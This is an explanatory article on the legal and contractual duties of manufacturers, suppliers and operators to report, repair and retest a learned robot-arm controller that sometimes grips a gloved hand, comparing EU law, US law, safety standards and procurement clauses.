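The manufacturer therefore still has a duty to repair, but it lacks two other useful duties. If it discovers the fault involving gloved hands, it has no express duty to warn the warehouse while it works on an update, although the warehouse could stop the arm the same day. It also doesn't have to investigate the causes of a near miss. An equivalent of Article 73 would require an investigation, but only after a serious incident.

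The Commission could fill part of this gap when it adds requirements that reflect Article 72. The Act defines monitoring after sale as a way to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, so a monitoring rule could reasonably include a duty to warn users. However, the amendment lets the Commission add these requirements only to Annex III, which covers design and construction and is an awkward place for duties about what a company does years later. The requirements would also cover only high-risk AI, which probably excludes the arm with a learned controller and an ordinary scanner.

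### Liability for software and missing updates

A company may also repair a robot because it will have to pay if the robot hurts someone. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It expressly treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

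Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The new directive keeps this defence but removes it in several cases where the cause was within the manufacturer's control. These cases include defects caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply updates itself or through another company.

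A manufacturer that can send new model weights to an arm over the internet therefore remains exposed to liability for years after the sale. If retraining fixes one fault but makes the arm drop heavy boxes on people, the manufacturer can't use the original version's safety as a defence. The same applies if it knows about the problem with gloved hands and sends no update. But the directive's preamble says that the directive itself doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, and that a manufacturer shouldn't be liable when the owner fails to install one.

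When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or gain new features. A manufacturer that sells an arm designed to learn from its surroundings therefore remains responsible for what the arm learns. However, a warehouse that makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive takes the threshold for substantial modification from product safety law where one exists, so the machinery definition determines who must compensate an injured worker as well as who must repair the arm.

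Because neural networks make it hard for a victim to prove what went wrong, the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Only people can claim, not companies, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. An injured operator could recover compensation under this law, but the warehouse couldn't recover the cost of a wrecked conveyor.

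Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a victim there generally can't invoke the directive directly against a private manufacturer, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. National laws will also differ because the directive lets states remove an important defence. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Even where states keep this defence, it would be weak for the gloved hands, since a test with a dummy hand would have revealed the fault.

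### US law: vehicles, household robots and workplaces

A US vehicle manufacturer must report to NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. It then has 60 days to notify the owners, and must repair or replace the vehicle or refund its price less depreciation. The remedy is free unless the vehicle is more than 15 years old. US courts have applied these duties from the time the manufacturer should have recognised the defect, so it can't postpone them by refusing to reach a conclusion. NHTSA can also investigate, decide that a defect exists and order a recall.

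For a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, notifying owners and offering them a free repair changes little. The public report matters more, because outsiders can use it to compare what the company promised with what its cars do later. NHTSA does not normally approve the software beforehand. It tracks how many vehicles receive the remedy and can open a query if the problem continues, as it did with Tesla and Waymo.

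A household robot would come under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. If the information is unclear, they normally have up to ten working days to investigate. The Commission negotiates most recalls with the company, but after a hearing it can order a repair, replacement or refund.

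Neither law covers the warehouse arm. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An employer must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. OSHA can order the employer to remove the hazard by a set date. No general federal law requires the arm's manufacturer to report the defect, tell other customers or supply a repair.

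This puts the duty on the party that knows least about the controller. The warehouse can stop the arm, slow it or fence it off, but it can't retrain a controller whose weights it doesn't have. If only the manufacturer knows about the fault, the warehouse may not even be in breach of its general duty, which covers only hazards that the employer or its industry recognises. Nobody has to tell a second warehouse that uses the same arm about an accident at the first.

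Private lawsuits fill some of the gap. Courts in many US states hold a manufacturer liable if it learns of a serious danger after the sale and fails to warn of it when a reasonable company would have. They are much less willing to require a recall. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A manufacturer may therefore satisfy its duty by sending warehouses a letter warning them to keep hands out of the bin, without changing the controller.

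### What safety standards add

Safety standards give more detail than any of these laws on how a company should find and repair a fault. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, a company that wants to modify a system in service must first authorise the change, analyse its effects on safety, return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects, and repeat the checks from there.

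An engineer can often show that changing a line of ordinary software affects only one function. Retraining may alter every weight in a network, so the same analysis could require the company to repeat its whole safety assessment each time. This is another reason to leave safety functions to separate equipment, which the company would only have to recheck against the controller's new movements.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning whether a system's design and performance are good enough, for example at recognising a person in an unusual pose. Developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios they don't know about. After release, they monitor vehicles in the field, evaluate what they find and decide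 whether to act. The standard's concepts would apply well to the gripper that closes on a gloved hand, but its scope doesn't include warehouse arms.

UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for autonomous vehicles, requires a company to keep its safety case up to date and link the claims in it to measurements from operation, called safety performance indicators. If a company claims that its vehicle gives pedestrians at least a metre of space, it should count how often the vehicle comes closer. Too many violations show that the claim is wrong even if nobody has been hurt. The manufacturer of a warehouse arm could do the same with the distance between the gripper and any detected hand, although the count would leave out hands that the sensors miss.

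Guidance specific to AI is newer and less demanding in form. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the existing road-vehicle standards to machine learning, including training data quality and safety checks during operation. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which isn't limited to vehicles, discusses AI both inside safety functions and in systems that a separate safety function supervises. It distinguishes AI that developers can assess with existing functional safety standards from AI that needs additional methods or for which adequate methods don't yet exist. It is a technical report and so contains only advice, but the committee has been working on a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

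A company can follow such a process and still leave the robot unrepaired. For example, its field monitoring might find the fault with gloved hands, and a committee might evaluate the fault and record a decision to accept the risk. A worker also can't sue the company for breach of a standard that it adopted voluntarily. For a company to have a duty to repair, someone must be able to demand the repair, and there must be a penalty for refusing.

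Standards can gain legal force indirectly. A certification body may withdraw a certificate, a court may treat failure to follow a standard as evidence of carelessness, and a regulator or buyer may make compliance compulsory. In the EU, a machine that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, but the manufacturer must still correct the machine if there is reason to believe it doesn't conform.

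### Do rare failures count as defects?

Suppose the manufacturer promised that its arm would complete 99.5% of grasps, and it completes 99.8%. The arm also closes on a gloved hand once in 20,000 grasps, or about once every 33 hours at 600 grasps an hour. Because this happens in only 0.005% of grasps, the arm still easily exceeds the promised completion rate.

Under the Machinery Regulation, whether a machine conforms depends on Annex III, not on the sales target. Annex III says that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a worker wearing gloves is easy to foresee. Even an arm with a high average doesn't conform if neither the scanner nor another safeguard stops the gripper in time.

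Annex III leaves room for learned controllers even if, as a manufacturer could object, all of them make some dangerous errors. The manufacturer may prevent an error from becoming a hazard by other means, such as a sensor that locks the gripper. The annex also provides that where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the machine must come as close to it as possible. That exception is little help to a manufacturer that could have fitted an inexpensive sensor, but it could matter for a failure that no existing sensor can detect.

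US case law addresses when rare failures make a vehicle part defective. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including foreseeable misuse. The court took "significant" to mean more than negligible, and also considered how serious the failures were. That test needs adapting for software because every copy may contain the same fault even if only one has met the conditions that trigger it. Waymo's flood-water recall followed a single incident, which shows that a company doesn't have to wait for a second. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court would ask what safety the injured worker was entitled to expect, and a robot that severs a finger once in 20,000 grasps would hardly meet that standard.

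The word "defect" can therefore cover such a controller. "Nonconformity" is harder to apply near the limit of what is acceptable, because the manufacturer's own risk assessment helps to determine what conforms. If the manufacturer judged that people reach into the bin too rarely to justify a sensor, it may sincerely believe that the arm complies. Article 10(9) then seems to require neither a repair nor a report, since both duties depend on nonconformity.

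If a member state finds that a machine poses a risk despite meeting every requirement, it must still order the company to remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it under Article 45 of the Machinery Regulation. But the national authority first has to learn about the arm, and the manufacturer has no clear duty to report it. The incident reports due by August 2028 also won't cover an arm whose AI isn't high-risk.

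## Duties to correct defects in contracts

A company that buys a robot can use the contract to demand help that public law doesn't guarantee. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets no deadline in days for correcting a defective robot arm, and no general US law requires the maker to repair one. Neither EU nor US product safety law makes the manufacturer pay for the extra staff a warehouse needs while a dangerous arm stands idle.

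To investigate a near miss, the warehouse needs the arm's logs and a copy of the exact model that was running. To plan its shifts, it needs to know how soon the supplier will respond, who will do the arm's work in the meantime and who will pay them. It also needs the right to stop using the arm without penalty. An owner can switch off its arm, but a company that rents one, or has promised its supplier a minimum number of picks, may have to keep paying while the arm does nothing.

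Contracts normally bind only the companies that sign them, so a second warehouse with the same robot arm has no rights under the first warehouse's contract. Contracts also cannot remove duties that a statute imposes, such as a manufacturer's liability to an injured worker under EU product liability rules.

### Notice of danger in US defence contracts

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has had a standard contract clause on safety defects since 2007. The current text, DFARS's *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023), is clause 252.246-7003 of the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The department rewrote much of the surrounding rulebook from 1 February 2026 but kept this clause, as DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) shows. Contracting officers must include it when they buy critical safety parts, systems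 and their subsystems, or repair and maintenance services, even for ordinary commercial products.

The clause depends on two definitions. A "safety impact" occurs if somebody dies, suffers a permanent disability or needs hospital treatment, if the forces lose a weapon system, or if property damage exceeds $1 million. A "critical safety item" is a part or piece of equipment with a characteristic whose failure, malfunction or absence could have a safety impact. The contractor must report:

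- every nonconformance in a part that the contract identifies as a critical safety item, even if it looks harmless
- any nonconformance or deficiency in a system or its components that may have a safety impact.

In *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Notification Requirements for Critical Safety Items* (Federal Register, 2007), the department explained why the rule for critical parts is so strict. Many of these parts come from small businesses that may not know what the parts are for, so they can't judge whether a flaw is dangerous.

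The definition of a critical safety item lists parts, assemblies and equipment but not software, so a learned controller would more naturally come under the rule for systems. If a robot arm closes its gripper on a gloved hand, someone could lose a finger, which is a permanent partial disability. The contractor would have to report the fault even if nobody had yet been hurt, because the rule covers anything that "may" have a safety impact. The clause doesn't define "deficiency", but the term presumably covers an arm that meets every requirement in the contract and is still dangerous.

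### Seventy-two hours and five working days

The contractor must notify both the contracting officer who awarded the contract and the one who administers it as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of discovering the problem or obtaining credible information about it. Information is credible if it supports a reasonable belief that an event has occurred or will occur. Within five working days, the contractor must also send a written account with a summary, a chronology, the items that may be affected as far as it knows, and a contact person for analysing and resolving the problem.

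One respondent to the department's draft of August 2005 objected that a 72-hour limit might lead to over-reporting, because contractors would have too little time to investigate. The department kept the limit, since the first notice only has to make the customer aware of the problem and start a discussion. It lengthened the period for the written account to five working days, and pointed out that vehicle manufacturers have the same period for reporting to their regulator. However, a vehicle manufacturer's five days start only when it has determined that a defect exists, while a defence contractor has to report on a reasonable belief.

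Even a 72-hour deadline for the first notice is long for a robot in constant use. The arm in the earlier example closes on a gloved hand about once in every 33 hours of work, so if it worked around the clock, it would do so about twice more before the notice was due.

The contractor must put the substance of the clause into subcontracts for critical safety parts, for systems and subsystems, and for maintenance. A subcontractor reports to the company above it, and to the two government officers if it knows who they are. One company objected that subcontractors could bypass the main contractor before it had a chance to check the information. The department replied that nothing prevents the main contractor from making its own evaluation. Direct reporting is sensible for safety because it prevents a robot maker from holding up a software supplier's warning to protect its own reputation.

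A notice is neither an admission of responsibility nor a release from liability. That should make contractors more willing to report early, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits. One company asked the government to cover claims by third parties, and the department refused because it can't promise unlimited compensation unless a statute allows it.

### What the government does with the notice

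The clause requires the contractor to report and help coordinate, but not to repair anything. The accompanying procedures, DFARS PGI's *Notification of potential safety issues*, assign the next steps to government staff. The officer who awarded the contract alerts the affected programme offices and asks for someone to assess the impact and recommend what to do. The officer who administers the contract checks that other offices that may have received the items know about the problem, and names someone to support the investigators. For replacement parts, the stock manager identifies the affected equipment and asks for engineering help.

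These steps should lead to an engineering investigation and to measures to reduce the risk. The procedures set no deadline for either. A respondent to the 2005 draft suggested a deadline for the government's reaction, but the department answered in the final rule that the time needed would depend on the circumstances. The procedures also contain no instruction to stop the equipment or to warn the people working beside it, although a commander can order both under other rules.

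### The clauses that supply the repair

The right to a repair comes from other parts of the contract, mainly *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), a standard clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which applies to all federal agencies.

| Situation | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| It finds the fault before accepting the arm | Reject the arm or require correction |
| It finds a latent defect after acceptance | Require free correction or replacement, or a partial refund |
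| The contractor fails to do this, and still hasn't acted 10 days after a notice of that failure | Have the work done elsewhere and charge the contractor |
| A warranty covers the fault | Use the remedies in the warranty |
| The warranty has expired and no other remedy remains | Ask for a free repair |

The duty in the last row is the weakest. According to DoD, the contracting officer must request a free repair or replacement if the contractor appears to be at fault, but the contractor does not have to agree. In many non-commercial purchases, the head of the contracting office must also approve any warranty, and may do so only if the expected benefits outweigh the cost.

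These remedies don't fit learned controllers well. Acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection could not have found. The contractor could argue that a reasonable inspector would have tried the arm with a gloved dummy hand, so the fault wasn't latent. If a later update introduced the fault, it didn't exist at acceptance, and the government would need a warranty or a separate acceptance of the update.

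The duty to report is also wider than the right to a repair. The inspection clause covers supplies that are defective in material or workmanship or don't meet the contract's requirements, and DoD's warranty rules define a defect as non-compliance with those requirements. The Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025) sets out the revised federal rules, which treat a nonconformance as critical if it is likely to endanger people, but danger alone does not make something a nonconformance. If the contract requires only that the arm complete 99.5% of its grasps, and the arm sometimes closes on gloved hands, the contractor must report the hazard but can argue that it has delivered what the government ordered.

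Having another company correct the arm at the contractor's expense is a workable remedy for a cracked bracket. To correct a learned controller, however, that company would need the weights, the training data and a licence to change them, and the inspection clause provides none of these.

A robot arm bought as a commercial product usually comes under different standard terms, FAR 52.212-4. These terms also let the government demand repair or replacement after acceptance, but only within a reasonable time and before the item's condition changes substantially for a reason other than the defect. A contractor could argue that an update that altered every model weight was such a change. For commercial products, the government must rely on the contractor's quality system instead of testing before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect products during production. The government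 may therefore never test the arm with a gloved hand unless the contract requires it.

Who pays to correct a defect depends on the type of contract. Under the FAR clause for cost-reimbursement contracts, the contractor must replace supplies that were nonconforming at delivery only where that clause or another part of the contract requires it. When the clause requires correction, the government normally reimburses the cost but pays no additional fee. Under some of the FAR's other standard clauses, which limit liability, a contractor generally doesn't pay for damage that a defect causes to other government property after acceptance.

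### The EU's model clauses for high-risk AI

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come closer to an express duty to repair. The supplier must immediately correct the system and inform the buyer if it has reason to think the system doesn't conform to the clauses. Like the other clauses, this duty applies only if the parties include it in their contract. The document describes itself as a working document that doesn't reflect the Commission's official position, and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses it.

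The current version of the clauses dates from February 2025 and replaced one from September 2023. The European Commission still offered it in May 2026, in *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The Commission's experts wrote the clauses for public bodies. According to a commentary quoted in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, private buyers may find parts of them useful but should assess each clause separately. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, also considers them a helpful reference for private companies.

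Unlike the US inspection clause, these clauses require the supplier to keep the system compliant from delivery until the agreement ends, and they define the system to include new versions. The supplier is therefore as responsible for a fault that an update introduces in the second year as for one present at delivery. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for work that follows from the clauses.

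| Subject | What the supplier must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state | Who supervises it, and how many systems per person |
| Testing | Test before delivery against set thresholds, and at the buyer's site on request | The thresholds |
| Records | Keep the logs under its control for the length of the agreement, then hand them over | Real-time access, which is optional |
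| Correction | Correct nonconformity immediately and inform the buyer | A deadline in days, and what happens in the meantime |
| Audit | Cooperate once a year, and after any substantial modification | Who can carry out a competent test |

The oversight terms closely follow Article 14 of the AI Act, so they don't require a person to approve each action. A buyer that wants a human in the loop, for example when the arm restarts after a near miss, has to write this into the annex on oversight measures, which is blank in the template.

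After an audit, the buyer can set a reasonable deadline for the supplier to remedy any defects found, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. But the sentence that creates this duty refers to breaches of "this article", which deals with audits. Read literally, it would cover a supplier that refused to cooperate with the auditor but not one whose robot arm closed on a person's hand. The drafters probably meant breaches of the whole agreement, since the audit report has to cover all of it. Buyers should correct the wording before they sign.

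Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, calls the clauses an empty shell. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he points out that the annex on accuracy is blank and the one on robustness almost blank. He argues that few public buyers have the skill to complete them, and that those who do hardly need a template. The objection is serious for robots. If the buyer leaves the accuracy annex blank, the supplier has promised only an "appropriate" level, and the two sides will have to argue about whether one closed gripper in 20,000 grasps is appropriate. Even so, the clauses include a continuing duty to repair, which gives a buyer more than an ordinary sales contract does.

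The clauses are also only a schedule to a larger contract, and they leave matters such as acceptance and liability to that contract, as the Commission said of the 2023 version (quoted by Sanchez-Graells). Their indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but not injuries. An ordinary warehouse arm with a separate safety scanner is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so a buyer might choose the "light" version of the clauses. In 2023, Sanchez-Graells noted that the light version had no default terms on corrective action or audit. A buyer of any robot that can injure people would do better to start with the high-risk version, even if the AI Act does not class the robot as high-risk.

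### Private sales terms

Few complete contracts for robots are public. US companies must file important contracts with the securities regulator, but they can black out terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. Standard terms and product manuals are more informative.

Universal Robots has long offered a warranty in its manuals against manufacturing and material faults for 12 months after the arm enters service, and no more than 15 months after shipment. The company provides the spare parts and the customer provides the labour. The warranty doesn't cover work by the dealer or customer, such as configuration or software downloads. A defect in a learned controller that another company installed on the arm would probably fall outside the warranty, because it isn't a fault in the arm's materials or manufacturing.

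Many European machinery sales use model conditions from Orgalim (formerly Orgalime), the engineering industry's association. Under the 2012 edition, the supplier must remedy defects in design, materials or workmanship that appear within a year of delivery, or within a shorter period if the buyer uses the machine more heavily than agreed. The buyer could argue that a badly trained controller is a defect in design. If a defect may cause damage, the buyer has to inform the supplier immediately. If the supplier fails to fix it by a final deadline, the buyer can have the work done at the supplier's expense or claim a price reduction of up to 15%. If the defect is substantial, the buyer can instead terminate the contract and claim compensation of up to 15% of the price.

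Suppose an arm costs €100,000, and the warehouse replaces it with two workers at €25 an hour each for 16 hours a day. That costs €800 a day, which would reach the €15,000 maximum in 19 days. If retraining and testing the controller took two months, the warehouse would pay these workers €48,000. The conditions also generally exclude lost production and lost profit.

Renting can put the customer in a better position than buying. Knightscope, an American company that rents out wheeled security robots, says in its securities filings that a subscription includes maintenance, support and unlimited software and firmware upgrades. The company has a reason to keep its robots working, because customers can decline to renew. But a right to every upgrade does not oblige the company to fix a particular fault by a particular date.

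### Licences for robot models

Developers of robot foundation models, which other companies adapt to their own machines, often promise nothing about safety. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence released its model π0 under the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence. The licence provides the work "as is", without warranties, excludes most liability for damages, and makes users responsible for deciding whether the work suits their purpose. A robot maker may offer its customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and must indemnify the model's contributors if that warranty leads to claims against them.

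OpenVLA, another published robot model, is subject to two sets of such terms. Its developers released the code under the MIT licence, which also excludes warranties, but they built the model on Meta's Llama 2, so Meta's licence and disclaimers apply to the weights. If a robot maker finds a fault in what the model learned before it was adapted to robots, the maker can't require OpenVLA's developers or Meta to fix it.

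But it has the weights and can retrain them itself. A company that rents access to a closed model over the internet may get a support contract and agreed response times, but it can't repair the model or stop the supplier from replacing it with a new version. For safety-critical robots, the buyer should want both a supplier with a duty to help and the means to act if that supplier fails or goes bankrupt.

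### How a duty breaks along the supply chain

Four companies may each control part of one robot arm: a model supplier, a robot maker that adapts the model, an integrator that adds the gripper and installs the cell, and the warehouse that operates the arm.

| Company | What it controls | How it can avoid the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Original weights and training data | Its licence disclaims all warranties |
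| Robot maker | Retrained weights, arm and updates | It blames the gripper or lighting, or its warranty has expired |
| Integrator | Gripper, scanner and layout of the cell | It installed the controller as supplied and has no access to the weights |
| Operator | Daily use and the stop button | It can stop the arm but not correct it |

The warehouse usually has a contract only with the integrator. If the integrator promises a repair within 30 days but the robot maker has promised the integrator only "reasonable efforts", the integrator has a duty it can't fulfill. It may pay a penalty, but the arm stays dangerous. Lawyers solve this with back-to-back terms, in which each company gets at least the same commitments from its supplier as it has made to its customer.

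The US defence clause extends the reporting duty through subcontracts, but it does not reach suppliers that have no subcontract. When a robot maker downloads an open model, it agrees to a public licence, and the model's developers do not sign the clause. The main contractor remains responsible for reporting problems with items from its subcontractors, but if the model's developers discover a dangerous flaw, they may not know that a military depot uses their model.

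### The gloved hand, from discovery to release

Suppose a robot arm closes on an operator's hand and she pulls free unhurt. This could happen at a US military depot, at a city's warehouse under the EU model clauses, or at a private company under the 2012 Orgalime conditions.

| Step | US defence contract | EU model clauses | Orgalime conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Contractor tells the government within 72 hours of credible information | No deadline; the supplier informs the buyer of corrective action | Buyer informs the supplier immediately |
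| Stop the arm | Not covered | The arm must have a way to stop safely, but nobody has to use it | Buyer takes reasonable measures to limit damage |
| Warn other users | Officers alert affected government offices | Not covered | Not covered |
| Keep evidence | Contractor writes a chronology | Supplier keeps the logs under its control | Not covered |
| Repair | Contractor, if the arm is nonconforming and a remedy still applies | Supplier, immediately, if the arm is nonconforming | Supplier, if the defect appears within a year |
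| Test again | Contractor's inspection system covers corrected supplies | New assessment after a substantial modification | No special test |
| Release | Government accepts corrected supplies | Left to the main contract | Not covered |

At the depot, the operator tells her supervisor, and the supervisor tells the contractor the same morning. The contractor has until Thursday morning to notify the two contracting officers and until the following Monday to submit the written account. The account must list any other arms that the contractor knows may have the fault. The department can then find those arms in other depots, which neither of the other arrangements ensures. But the clause does not require anyone to switch off the first arm on Monday.

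At the city's warehouse, the operator's report gives the supplier reason to consider whether the arm conforms. If the city set a test for gloved hands in the annex on accuracy or robustness, the arm clearly fails. If it didn't, the supplier may reply that the arm's overall success rate is appropriate. The supplier keeps the logs, but the record-keeping clause doesn't cover the exact weights or the camera images, both of which engineers need to reproduce the failure.

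In the private warehouse, if the near miss happens 11 months after delivery, the supplier has to remedy the fault. If it happens at 13 months, the warehouse may have to pay for the repair, even if the fault was in the model's weights from the beginning. A time limit is reasonable for bearings and belts because they wear out gradually, but weights don't wear out, and a rare fault in them can easily take more than a year to appear.

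None of the three arrangements specifies how to show that the repair worked. The EU clauses come closest, because retraining may count as a substantial modification and lead to a new assessment, unless the supplier planned for it in the original one. Even then, the supplier carries out the new assessment itself. Under all three arrangements, a company could return the retrained arm to service after it passes a test with the same grey glove.

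### Analysis: terms that would close the gaps

The terms below are a proposal, and the numbers in them are starting points for negotiation.

| Gap | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| A dangerous arm can meet the contract | Any repeatable behaviour that could seriously injure someone in the agreed operating domain is a defect, whatever the average success rate |
| Nobody has to stop the arm | The operator may stop it at once, without penalty, and fees pause until release |
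| Warnings don't reach all users | Each company passes on a credible report within 24 hours, and the robot maker warns every customer using the affected version |
| The dangerous period before the repair | Within 24 hours, the supplier proposes a restriction, a rollback or a physical safeguard; the arm stays off until the buyer agrees |
| Missing evidence | The supplier preserves the logs, images and exact weights, and gives the buyer's investigator access |
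| No one else can make the repair | An independent escrow agent holds the weights, training tools and necessary data, and releases them if the supplier fails to act |
| Weak proof of repair | An independent tester runs an agreed number of trials with gloves and people absent from the training data, and repeats the earlier safety tests |
| The buyer pays for the delay | The supplier pays for repair, tests and interim staff, under a separate limit from the general liability cap |
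| The warranty ends too early | The duty to correct safety-critical defects lasts as long as the supplier permits the arm's use |
| The model supplier promises nothing | The robot maker accepts responsibility for the model as if it had trained it |

The buyer should also sign the release. The arm then stays off until a named person has seen the test results, which puts a human in the loop for the only decision in the process that doesn't have to be made within seconds. Signing shouldn't free the supplier from liability, or suppliers will press for an early signature.

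Suppliers will object that an open-ended duty makes a robot impossible to price. They are partly right, because a small robot maker can't insure against every fault in a model that somebody else trained. The parties could agree on a support period of, say, ten years, after which the supplier must either extend it or tell the buyer to retire the arm. They could also limit interim staffing to 90 days, which would cost at most €72,000 in the example above, nearly three-quarters of the arm's price. The supplier will charge for this in advance, but the expense also gives it a reason to fit a warmth sensor that locks the gripper, because the warehouse could then restart the arm within days.

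A company buying a single robot arm has little power to negotiate such terms. Large buyers and public bodies have more, and an industry association could put a shorter version into its model conditions. The duties to stop, warn and preserve evidence should come first, since they demand little of suppliers unless something goes wrong. A buyer who can't get even these duties may do better to choose an arm whose safety doesn't depend on the learned controller recognising a hand.
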